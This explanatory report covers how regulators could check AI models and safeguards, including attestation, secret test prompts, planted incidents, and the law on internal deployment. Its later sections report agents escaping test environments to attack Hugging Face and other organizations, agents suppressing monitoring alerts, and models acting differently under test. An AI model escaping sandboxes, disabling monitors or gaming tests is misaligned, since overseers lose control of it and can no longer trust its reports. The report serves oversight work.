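Even if a firm runs the approved model, a re-run can give a slightly different result, because the order of the steps affects rounding in floating-point arithmetic. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 after each addition, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. In a real service, the order varies with the chip, the software and the other requests in the batch. A tiny difference can change one token, and every later token may then differ.

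One way to deal with this is to remove the variation. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that gives bit-for-bit identical results every time, so a checker only has to see whether two outputs are equal. *DiFR* reports that special routines can remove much of the variation, including the effect of other requests in the batch, as long as the model, software and type of chip stay the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls whole-number arithmetic the simplest fix, since adding whole numbers in a different order gives the same total. Whole-number arithmetic would involve the same kind of changes to the model as Sable's copy.

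If Northgate doesn't want to change how it serves N-1, the checker can instead reproduce the differences exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that two widely used programs for running language models gave repeatable results, without settings that slow them down, if the checker knew enough about the original run. Cankaya also wrote software that imitates several types of NVIDIA GPU, so the checker doesn't need the same chips. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces a GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor.

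The third approach is to tolerate small differences. *TAO* (2025) sets an error limit for each operation and accepts any result within it. This suits a firm with many types of chips, where *DiFR* predicts that statistical comparisons will remain necessary. But a cheat can exploit the tolerance. Cankaya's examples are hiding messages in the answers, changing the software without reporting it, and adding undeclared requests to a batch.

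Song measured how much computation a cheating firm could skip while staying within one such rounding limit. On a model with 4 billion weights, a firm that always knew which steps had the least effect could have skipped 12 to 15 percent of the computation for texts of about 4,000 tokens, and 34 to 55 percent for texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. A safety regulator might not care about this form of cheating, because the skipped steps would barely change the answers. Undeclared requests are more serious because they could be secret work.

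For Northgate, exact matching looks like the better choice. The approval file could list the permitted chips and software, and the log could record which requests shared a batch. A single mismatch still wouldn't prove fraud, because chips occasionally make errors. Inspectors should run the entry again and look for repeated mismatches.

### How ready the tools are

Ansari's two surveys from 2026 rate 40 mechanisms for governing AI, 20 based on hardware and 20 that apply while a model is in use. These are the ratings for the tools in question:

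| Tool | Rating | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable | April |
| Attestation with existing commercial hardware | Near-term | April |
| Attestation that can resist a determined owner | Requires research and development | April |
| Attested inference | Near-term, roughly 2 to 3 years | September |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Requires research and development, roughly 5 to 10 years | September |
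| Hardware certificate for each answer | Requires research and development, roughly 5 to 10 years | September |

Ansari assigned the ratings in the September survey, and a second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms. They agreed on five, and the second person was more cautious about the other two. The survey does not rate re-running logged requests. It describes zero-knowledge proofs as working only for small models. That was out of date by November, when Solberg reported proofs for models with 32 billion and 401 billion weights. Cost is still a serious obstacle, so five years might still be a fair guess for routine use.

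Ansari also reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 22, 2026, and found that none of them offered customers attested inference through its API. Google and Amazon sold protected computers but did not use them to provide attested inference for their model services. Ansari left out Microsoft Azure, reasoning that its service mostly repackaged OpenAI's, but Bicakci found a confidential service there, so the gap is slightly narrower than the survey suggests. Ansari blames the gap on the companies' product decisions, since the technology exists. If that is right, a regulator could close much of it by making attestation a condition of approval.

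The September survey also rates each mechanism against different adversaries. Against a state-level operator that runs its own computers, it rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms as inadequate. The other three (attested inference, signatures on a model's use of tools, and limits on the number of requests) give only partial protection. Zero-knowledge proofs rate as inadequate here because no company sells them, so the rating depends little on the strength of the mathematics. Ansari rates attested inference as adequate against an operator with medium resources. Northgate probably falls between those two levels.

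### What each kind of evidence covers

Even a perfect proof applies only to the computation it describes.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | Northgate has the approved file | Which file is running |
| Attestation | A protected chip loaded N-1 and wrote this answer | Answers from chips that send no report, and reports signed with a stolen key |
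| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights, or a whole-number copy of them, give this answer | Answers without a proof |
| Re-running a random sample | Nearly all the logged answers came from N-1 | Answers missing from the log |

Northgate could attach a valid attestation to one answer and send the next one from N-2. Customers could prevent this if their software rejected every answer without a valid attestation, much as a web browser warns about a site without a valid security certificate. This would protect only customers whose software did the check, and a large client that wanted N-2 could agree to switch the check off.

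A proof also doesn't show that only one model processed the request. According to Song, it shows that the firm possesses a record of a computation that follows the rules, whichever chips did the work. Northgate could run N-2 on the same request for its own purposes and still give the customer a genuine answer and proof from N-1.

All of this evidence starts with a received answer or a logged request, so it is of little help in detecting secret internal use. Northgate could give every customer a valid proof that N-1 answered them while its engineers ran N-2 on chips without attestation or logs, in its own data centers or another company's. Detecting this would require other evidence, such as workload records from the chips.

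## How could a regulator find out that required safeguards are missing?

Even if Northgate proved that N-1 wrote every answer, it could have switched off the biological weapons filter, because the filter is separate software. How easily a regulator could find out depends mostly on whether the safeguard changes what a customer sees. A working filter does, because the customer gets a refusal instead of an answer. But the answers stay the same if Northgate deletes its logs early or stops reading its safety alerts.

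An approval might require several safeguards besides Northgate's filter and logs:

| Safeguard | Can a customer see it working? | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | The share of prohibited requests that the model declines |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes, though a block can look like the model's own refusal | Blocked test requests, records of the filter's decisions, attestation |
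| Usage monitoring | Only if the firm suspends an account | The share of planted suspicious conversations that staff notice, and how fast |
| Log retention | No | Prompt retrieval of requests that the regulator itself sent months earlier |
| Safety staffing | No | Payroll, shift rosters, time taken to deal with alerts |
| Security of the weights | No | Access records, and attempted break-ins by testers the regulator hires |

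### Prompts the firm has never seen

Testers can probe a filter by sending prohibited requests and checking the replies. This works only if Northgate doesn't know about the test. Specialists working for the regulator would write a large bank of prohibited requests and keep it secret. Officials would send these requests from ordinary paid accounts, as in the black-box tests for swapped models, and scatter them among harmless questions. Graders would mark each reply as a block or a leak. Northgate logs every request, and its engineers could find the test requests and train the filter on them, so testers should use each one only once. An audit of 300 requests a month would use 3,600 a year.

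Suppose the service blocks all 300 requests. If the filter let through 1 percent of such requests, the chance of 300 blocks in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. The regulator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the leak rate is below about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* requests gets through, the leak rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, so showing that it is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 requests.

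A perfect score is usually too much to demand. The approval file sketched earlier lets the filter miss 2 percent of a secret test set, so the regulator needs to know whether the leak rate has risen above that, say to 5 percent. If p₀ is the approved rate and p₁ the higher one, the number of requests is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The constants 1.645 and 1.282 again correspond to a 5 percent false alarm rate and a 90 percent chance of detection. With rates of 2 and 5 percent, the numerator is 0.230 + 0.279 ≈ 0.510. Dividing by 0.03 gives 17.0, and squaring that gives about 290 requests.

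The formula is an approximation, and leaks come in whole numbers. If the regulator fails any service with 10 or more leaks in 290 requests, a filter that leaks exactly the permitted 2 percent fails about 7 percent of audits, and one that leaks 5 percent fails about 92 percent. Raising the cutoff to 11 leaks lowers those figures to about 3 and 86 percent. Larger increases take far fewer requests to detect, with about 60 needed for a rise from 2 to 10 percent and about 2,000 for a rise from 2 to 3 percent.

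These figures assume that the requests are independent. Testers who reword one question about a toxin 289 times learn little more than they would from asking it once. The leak rate also depends on how hard the testers try. A filter might stop nearly every plain request but miss a third of those hidden inside a short story, so the approval file should give separate limits for plain and disguised requests.

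Testers can't tell from a block alone which safeguard caused it. N-1 has had refusal training, so it declines many dangerous requests even without the filter, and good refusal training can hide the fact that the filter is off. If N-1 alone answered 10 percent of dangerous requests, testers would need to send 29 to have a 95 percent chance of exposing a missing filter. If it answered only 0.5 percent, they would need to send about 600.

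The regulator could check for the filter without sending any dangerous requests. It would run its reference copies of N-1 and the filter separately and look for requests that N-1 answers but the filter blocks. Many of these would be harmless biology questions that the filter blocks by mistake. If the live service answered 20 of them, Northgate must have switched the filter off or changed it. The firm's record of weekly patches would show whether an approved update explained the result.

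### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. In a laboratory test, the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software monitored steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and ran the pollution controls fully when these matched a test. On the road it cut the controls back, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

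The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, was not looking for cheating when it commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars in ordinary driving with portable equipment. In 2014 the researchers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both models met the limit in the laboratory. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so neither diesel engines in general nor the equipment explained the high readings.

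Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions explained the results, and in December 2014 it recalled the cars for a software update. The California Air Resources Board tested the updated cars on the road and found that they still polluted too much. It then designed a new laboratory test that repeated one part of the standard cycle, and emissions rose as the test went on. Regulators also withheld approval of the 2016 diesel models. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, about seven years after the first cars went on sale.

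Northgate's software could also look for signs of testing, such as a string of prohibited requests with no ordinary conversation between them. An AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test, even if nobody at the firm intended that. Officials can make their prompts and accounts more realistic, but they also need measurements from actual customer use, like the on-road measurements.

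The regulator could use Northgate's traffic logs to check for a missing filter. It would draw logged conversations at random, run its own copy of the filter on them, and look for any that the filter blocks but Northgate answered. Suppose the filter would block one real request in 1,000, mostly harmless ones, and Northgate has exempted customers who send 5 percent of the traffic. Then one logged conversation in 20,000 would contain an answer that the filter should have blocked, and a sample of 60,000 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. This method would detect even an exemption for large corporate clients. Like re-running logged requests to look for a swapped model, it raises privacy problems and works only if the logs are complete.

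### Grok's image restrictions

In 2026, outsiders repeatedly tested a safeguard that X, Elon Musk's social network, had announced for Grok, the built-in chatbot made by his AI company xAI. In late December 2025, X let users edit posted photographs with Grok, and many used it to undress women in the pictures. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. On January 14, 2026, X announced technical measures to stop Grok's account on the network from putting real people into revealing clothing.

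Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters then tested the curbs. They uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other, asked Grok for provocative or humiliating versions, and often said that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts between January 14 and 16 and with 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28, according to the full story, which also ran as the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. When asked about the results, xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies." ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts every time, so a working restriction was possible.

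The success rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but with samples this small, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Ninety-eight prompts were enough to show that the restriction often failed, but too few to show whether it was improving. Grok also rarely explained its refusals. Only seven replies described a request as inappropriate, and in other cases it returned an error, a picture of somebody else or nothing.

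In a mid-January analysis, a think tank found that an overwhelming majority of user-generated Grok content showed nudity or sexual activity (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*). This method comes closer to observing actual use, but it gives weaker evidence of a breach. Grok had a "spicy mode" for adult content, so many of the images may have followed the company's rules.

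In the Netherlands, Offlimits, a group that fights online sexual abuse, took xAI and X to court. According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), the companies' lawyers wrote on March 6 that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still permitted such images. They said strict limits on images of real people in revealing clothing had applied worldwide since at least January 20, a week before the reporters' second round of prompts. On March 9, after meeting the lawyers, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualized video from a photograph of a real person, without Grok checking for consent.

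*Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that xAI argued at the hearing that it could not stop all abuse and should not pay for the actions of malicious users. The judge noticed that the companies had claimed both that some of the prohibited images were impossible to generate and that no one could guarantee 100 percent compliance. An agreed leak rate would avoid this contradiction, because a firm could admit to a few leaks and still show that it met its approval condition.

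The court found that Offlimits had raised reasonable doubt and that the companies had not shown that their measures worked. It did not require Offlimits to work out why the safeguards had failed. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the court also rejected the argument that only users were responsible. Each defendant faced a penalty of €100,000 a day for disobeying the order. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) reports a cap of €10 million, which a defendant would reach after 100 days.

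After the March 9 meeting, the companies' lawyers asked Offlimits for its exact prompts, the account it had used, and the dates and results, so that their clients could investigate. A firm needs this information to fix a fault, but a dishonest one could block those prompts, watch that account and change nothing else. Northgate's regulator could give the firm half of the prompts that got past its filter, allow a week for repairs, then send the other half from new accounts. If the filter then blocked only the disclosed prompts, Northgate would not have fixed the underlying fault.

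Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, was still investigating X in October (Ofcom, 2026). It had used its formal powers to collect information on how X assessed risks, handled complaints and decided what to remove. While doing so, it discovered that accounts without a confirmed age could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults. X then changed its service. But a regulator can lack the power to investigate a safeguard that is easy to test. The law did not let Ofcom investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images, although xAI had added restrictions there after discussions with Ofcom.

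### Checking what customers can't see

Switching off a filter for one group of customers usually requires changing a settings file. Most large software companies keep a configuration log, which records each change, when it was made and who made it. A regulator could require Northgate to keep such a log for every safeguard and send in a hash of it every hour, as it might for its traffic logs. Inspectors could then compare the log with the approval file and ask about every exemption.

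Northgate writes its own settings log, so inspectors should check it against records that the firm keeps for other reasons. Suppose Northgate bills its customers for 1 billion requests in a day and the filter records 950 million decisions. The other 50 million requests did not go through the filter. The filter also uses chips, so its share of computing time should not fall while traffic is rising. To hide an exemption, Northgate would have to falsify its bills, chip records and settings log consistently.

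To check usage monitoring, inspectors could plant test cases, as airport security agencies do with mock weapons. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the U.S. Department of Homeland Security had gotten mock explosives or weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The checkpoints had staff and scanners, so inspecting the equipment alone would have found little wrong.

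At Northgate, the regulator could use its accounts to hold 100 conversations that look like someone gradually working toward a pathogen. One or two senior people at the firm might know about the exercise, but the monitoring staff would not. Suppose the approval requires the staff to flag 90 percent of such conversations within a day, and they flag 80 of the 100. A team that met the standard would flag 80 or fewer in only about one in 500 exercises. The regulator should also plant harmless conversations, because otherwise staff could pass by flagging almost everyone.

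Ofcom plans a similar check on how quickly X reviews reported content. X promised to review reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and to assess at least 85 percent of them within 48 hours. Its first quarterly figures met both targets, and Ofcom will cross-check them against its own tests. Ofcom remains concerned about how effectively X takes down illegal material, which fast review does not guarantee.

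Log retention is simple to test if the regulator keeps copies of the requests it sends. Eleven months after an audit, officials could ask Northgate, without warning, for the records of 50 requests from their own accounts and give it one day to produce them. If the firm had deleted a random tenth of its logs, the chance that all 50 records would survive is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. Officials should not reveal beforehand which accounts were theirs, or Northgate could preserve those records and delete others. Staffing and physical security leave fewer such traces, so checking them mostly requires site inspections.

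### Proof that a filter ran

Attestation, the signed hardware report that can show which model wrote an answer, can also cover a filter. *Proof-of-Guardrail* applies it to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as searching the web. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, wanted users of someone else's agent to be able to confirm that a safety filter had checked a reply. Their system works like this:

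1. The developer puts a publicly available filter inside a wrapper program, which handles everything that enters or leaves the agent.
2. The wrapper starts in a trusted execution environment, and the hardware records a hash of its code.
3. The developer loads the private agent afterwards, so its instructions stay secret.
4. For each reply, the hardware signs a report containing the wrapper's hash and a hash of the request and reply.
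5. The user computes the expected hashes and checks that they match.

The team ran this on Amazon's protected servers with an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They altered a line of the filter's code 10 times, a byte of the report 100 times and the reply 100 times, and the check caught every change. Filtering and writing replies took 25 to 38 percent longer than on an ordinary server, and signing the report added about a tenth of a second. The protected server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, at about 19 cents instead of one. Most of the difference came from the memory the protected setup needed, so the ratio is a poor guide to what Northgate would pay.

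A filter with a valid report can still work poorly. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters in the experiment, caught only 54 percent of the unsafe material in a public collection of toxic chats. Any filter required by an approval would need testing with prohibited prompts, however strong the proof that it ran. Jin and colleagues also warn that a dishonest developer could study a public filter and find ways around it, and that an agent able to run commands inside the protected environment might bypass the filter.

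The experiment also did not verify which model did the filtering. The wrapper sent text to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, the same marketplace for model access that appeared in the studies of swapped models, and the attestation showed only that the wrapper had requested Llama Guard. To verify which model responded, Northgate would have to run the filter's weights inside the protected environment too.

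Approval would remove one of these weaknesses. The filter in *Proof-of-Guardrail* has to be public because any user might want to check it, whereas Northgate could give its filter to the regulator alone. The regulator would still have to know what the hash stood for. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a design for protecting the services that pass requests between customers and models, points out that attestation establishes which code ran, but that the code is trustworthy only if someone has audited the source and can rebuild the same program from it. If Northgate patched its filter every week, the regulator would have to rebuild it and register a new hash each time.

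### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Inspectors can also disagree with a firm about whether a safeguard was required at all. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets risk thresholds and the safeguards for each. California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its published safety plans. Days after the release, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking that law, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

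The group said that the framework required special protections at that risk level to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that they were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said its safety report for the model had clarified it.

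The model had other safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page describes refusal training, automatic monitors for suspicious activity, and a system that sent risky traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2. Outsiders could have tested some of these, but the results would not have settled the dispute, because both sides agreed on most of the facts and disagreed about what the framework meant.

OpenAI's position has two weak points. It published its reading of the rule in the same document that announced the model, when the rule was already binding. It also admitted having no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relying on indirect tests. But the Midas Project worked from public documents and could not see what protections OpenAI used internally. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

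The group made another accusation in September. In May, OpenAI had promised in a newer document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI answered that it was confident it had complied, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. This accusation is much easier to judge than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can check for a missing rating by reading the reports.

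An approval could prevent much of this argument by stating exactly what triggers each safeguard and who decides whether the trigger has occurred. If Northgate had to add a protection once a model could work alone for eight hours, the approval file would specify the test for that ability and the passing score. Where no good test exists, the approval could require the protection until the regulator agrees that the firm can drop it.

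### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over safeguards that were missing during OpenAI's own testing. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment that was meant to be isolated and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

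The state calls this a public nuisance and an unfair business practice, and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. It had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

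Much of what California knows seems to come from OpenAI and the victim. The complaint cites more than 80 occasions during testing when agents slipped out of OpenAI's control, a count that the company itself gave to the attorney general's office. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta publicly cited "80 known incidents." But the complaint says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

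The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. An absence of alerts may therefore mean that nothing is wrong or that the monitoring has been disabled. To check, a firm could plant a fake incident every hour and investigate whenever the expected alert did not arrive. The fake incidents would have to resemble the agents' own misbehavior, because an agent that suppressed only alerts about itself would let all the others through.

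Testing N-1 from outside would not have revealed the alleged gaps, because they were in experimental models that OpenAI's customers could not use. Whether approval conditions would apply to such models depends on whether the law counts work inside the company as deployment.

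## Does using a model only inside the firm count as deployment?

Product laws usually apply when a firm sells something. A developer can get valuable work from an AI model for months without selling it, so a regulator needs to know whether the law treats that use as deployment, treats it as research or doesn't cover it.

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025), one of the first detailed studies of this question, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only within the organization that developed it. Taken literally, this includes safety testing, because testers also have access to the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it more narrowly. An internally deployed model is performing tasks and creating value for the company, while a model under development is not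 yet operational.

### Where testing ends

Suppose Northgate's safety team puts N-2 in a sealed environment, asks it to break into a dummy network, scores the attempt and deletes the results. This is evaluation, which Northgate's approval allows. If 500 engineers use N-2 to write code for the billing system, Northgate has deployed the model, even if it calls the project a pilot.

Many cases fall in between. Northgate might lend N-2 to 50 engineers for two weeks to see whether they work faster. This is a fair test of the model's usefulness, but if the company keeps the code, it has also used an unapproved model for two weeks of real work.

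The hardest case is N-2 helping to build its successor, N-3. N-2 might write the training software, choose the data and run the experiments. Northgate would rightly call this research, but it would also be relying on N-2's work, much as it relies on its staff. Kwon and Casper point out that the company describes such a system as research while using it operationally.

A regulator could distinguish evaluation from use by asking what Northgate does with N-2's output. Evaluation produces information about N-2. If the output becomes code, data or decisions that serve another purpose, such as building N-3, Northgate is using the model. Some cases are still hard to classify under this test. For example, safety testers may want to know how good N-2 is at AI research, and the natural way to find out is to let it try to improve a training method. If it succeeds and Northgate adopts the method for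 N-3, Northgate has used the model, even though the evaluation was genuine.

### Why firms do it

Stix and colleagues give two main reasons why companies keep models to themselves. One is to gain a head start. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and a model that does some of their work helps the company build a better model sooner, which speeds up work on the one after that. The leading firm could therefore pull further ahead. The other reason is secrecy, since a company can reveal less to its competitors by releasing less.

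By then, AI was writing much of the companies' code. Google's systems wrote more than a quarter of its new code in 2024, according to Stix and colleagues. Kwon and Casper cite a later remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code.

Models can also do more inside a company because they face fewer restrictions. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. This is partly justified because the users are employees the company knows and can discipline. But an internal model may also be able to read private code, write to experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems. Some employees can rewrite its instructions, so a malicious or careless employee could get it to do something harmful.

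People outside Northgate would have little chance of noticing anything odd about N-2, whereas users spotted within days that Meta's leaderboard version of Llama 4 was unusually chatty.

Stix and colleagues worry about two outcomes in particular. A model that secretly pursues its own goals could gain resources and influence while helping to develop its successors, or a company could gain enough power through rapid internal progress to threaten democratic institutions. Both outcomes are hypothetical, and they acknowledge that little is publicly known about how companies use their internal models. OpenAI has since disclosed that agents inside the company had switched off monitoring, which makes the first outcome somewhat easier to believe but is not evidence that the agents had long-term goals.

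### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and found three gaps. First, it is often unclear whether these measures cover internal use. Second, their checks happen once or at fixed intervals, while internal systems keep changing. Third, regulators cannot know which internal systems exist.

The second gap is that a model used only inside a company can keep changing after it is assessed, because no outside customers need a stable version. Suppose Northgate assesses N-2 in January. In February it trains the model on its own code every day, connects it to new tools and lets it work with other models. By March, N-2 may be able to do things that nobody assessed. Each change could look too small to report, especially if Northgate decides what counts as a significant change, as SB 53 and RAISE allow. The EU's rules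 have a similar weakness, because the provider judges whether a change has undermined its earlier safety case.

The third gap is circular. Officials must know that the law covers a company and its model before they can demand documents, but those documents contain the facts they need to establish this, such as how much computation went into training and what the model does. Other industries avoid this problem by involving regulators earlier. American nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies must submit their trial plans to the FDA before testing on people.

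Northgate's regulator is better off because it already knows about N-2. It would have the same problem if Northgate trained N-3 without telling anyone.

### Europe: "for own use"

The AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name, and Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) treats its coverage as an open question. One argument for coverage is that the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system "for own use". That would seem to cover Northgate giving N-2 to its engineers in Dublin. Apollo Research suggests three other grounds for coverage. The Act could apply because Northgate made N-2 available for business use on the EU market, because staff in the EU used it, or because people in the EU used output that N-2 had produced elsewhere.

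The Act's duties on systemic risk apply to general-purpose models, but for models its scope clause mentions only "placing on the market". Recital 97, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, helps to close this gap by treating a model as on the market when its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. N-2 connected to Northgate's code and tools would be such a system. The recital exempts some purely internal uses, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the rules. Recitals guide interpretation and do not create duties by themselves, so a company could still challenge this reading in court.

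Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development.

Apollo Research reads the scientific exemption narrowly. It compares the wording with EU chemicals law, which treats scientific research as small-scale work done under controlled conditions and not aimed at a product. A model deliberately trained to deceive, so that researchers can study deception, would qualify, as would one that simulates how a fruit fly moves. N-2 would not qualify while it was helping to build N-3, because Northgate intends to sell N-3. But the Commission might take a broader view of science and include projects as large as CERN's particle collider. Apollo Research wants more oversight of internal deployment, so it has a stake in the narrow reading, but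 the words "sole purpose" support that reading.

Even if the Act covers N-2, officials might learn little about it. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance for developers, requires a detailed report on a model when the company places it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the main document is a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. The company must also report serious incidents throughout the model's life, but those reports cover failures, not ordinary use.

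### The American measures

SB 53 and RAISE are more explicit about internal use, though both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Northgate would therefore owe the public no transparency report on N-2 while the model stayed inside the company. Instead, both laws require large developers to do four things:

- explain in their safety plans how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight;
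- review those assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company;
- send officials confidential summaries of the assessments, normally every quarter;
- state in an incident report whether the incident involved internal use.

Neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results. If Northgate decided that 500 engineers out of 2,000 was not extensive, officials would struggle to prove otherwise. The summaries also omit the underlying test data, so officials cannot check them independently.

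New York adds a useful requirement that large developers file a statement with the state before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there, and renew it every two years. Officials can learn from these filings which companies to watch, but not which models those companies use internally. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so Northgate might avoid it by keeping N-2 out of the state.

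The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. Northgate would arguably still have to take part in the testing program and hand over N-2's weights on request, because the duty to participate does not depend on release. But the bill's main sanction is a ban on releasing a model without taking part, and Northgate does not plan to release N-2. According to Kwon and Casper, a company could run a powerful internal model for years in breach of the bill, and officials would probably find out only through a whistleblower or an eventual release.

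| Northgate's activity | EU AI Act, on Apollo Research's reading | Would SB 53 and RAISE count it as "extensive" use? | Breach of Northgate's fourth condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed safety test of N-2 | Exempt as testing before deployment | Probably not | No |
| Two-week pilot whose code the company keeps | Probably covered | Unclear | Yes, unless the regulator agreed to it |
| 500 engineers coding with N-2 | Covered | Probably | Yes |
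| N-2 helping to build N-3 | Covered, because the research serves a product | Probably | Yes |
| A copy of N-2 retrained only to study deception | Probably exempt as scientific research | Probably not | Unclear |

The entries for Europe assume that the work, or its output, has some connection to the EU.

Stix and colleagues were more optimistic about the law. They examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU and found that most uses of the word "deploy" could extend beyond public release. Both findings can be true, because a lawyer can often make a plausible case for the broad reading, but a regulator that wants to fine Northgate needs the court to accept it.

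### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission's first dispute over internal models is about tests that went wrong. Days after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked three other organizations during cybersecurity tests. Officials said both companies had briefed the Commission before going public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express).

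In late August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal information requests to AI developers. Some of the requests asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In October, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

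ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described a further round of questions in Lisbon in November. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. She said that companies do report incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, even an honest developer could not have told officials everything.

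The reporting has also been incomplete. OpenAI sent the Commission a report on agents that had hijacked a German website (Reuters, *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*). But the Commission acknowledged that the company had not filed a required report on a May incident in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software library (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

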